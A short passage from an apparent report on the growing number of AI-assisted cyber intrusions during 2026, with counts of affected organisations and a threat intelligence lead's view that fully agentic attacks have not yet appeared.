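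The reports became more frequent during 2026, and the confirmed results grew from none in Unit 42's recovered session in May to nine organisations in October. This may not be a trend, because the attackers had different skills and resources, and companies were looking harder for AI by the autumn. Several of the cases also share the same model or agent platform, so they aren't fully independent. This overlap also suggests that other attackers could repeat them fairly easily.

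People who see many intrusions can give a better impression of how often this happens, though it is still only an impression. Sherrod DeGrippo, who leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, told CyberScoop that attackers use AI at every stage, but "right now it's piece by piece by piece." She said fully agentic attacks, which combine all the stages, are still to come.
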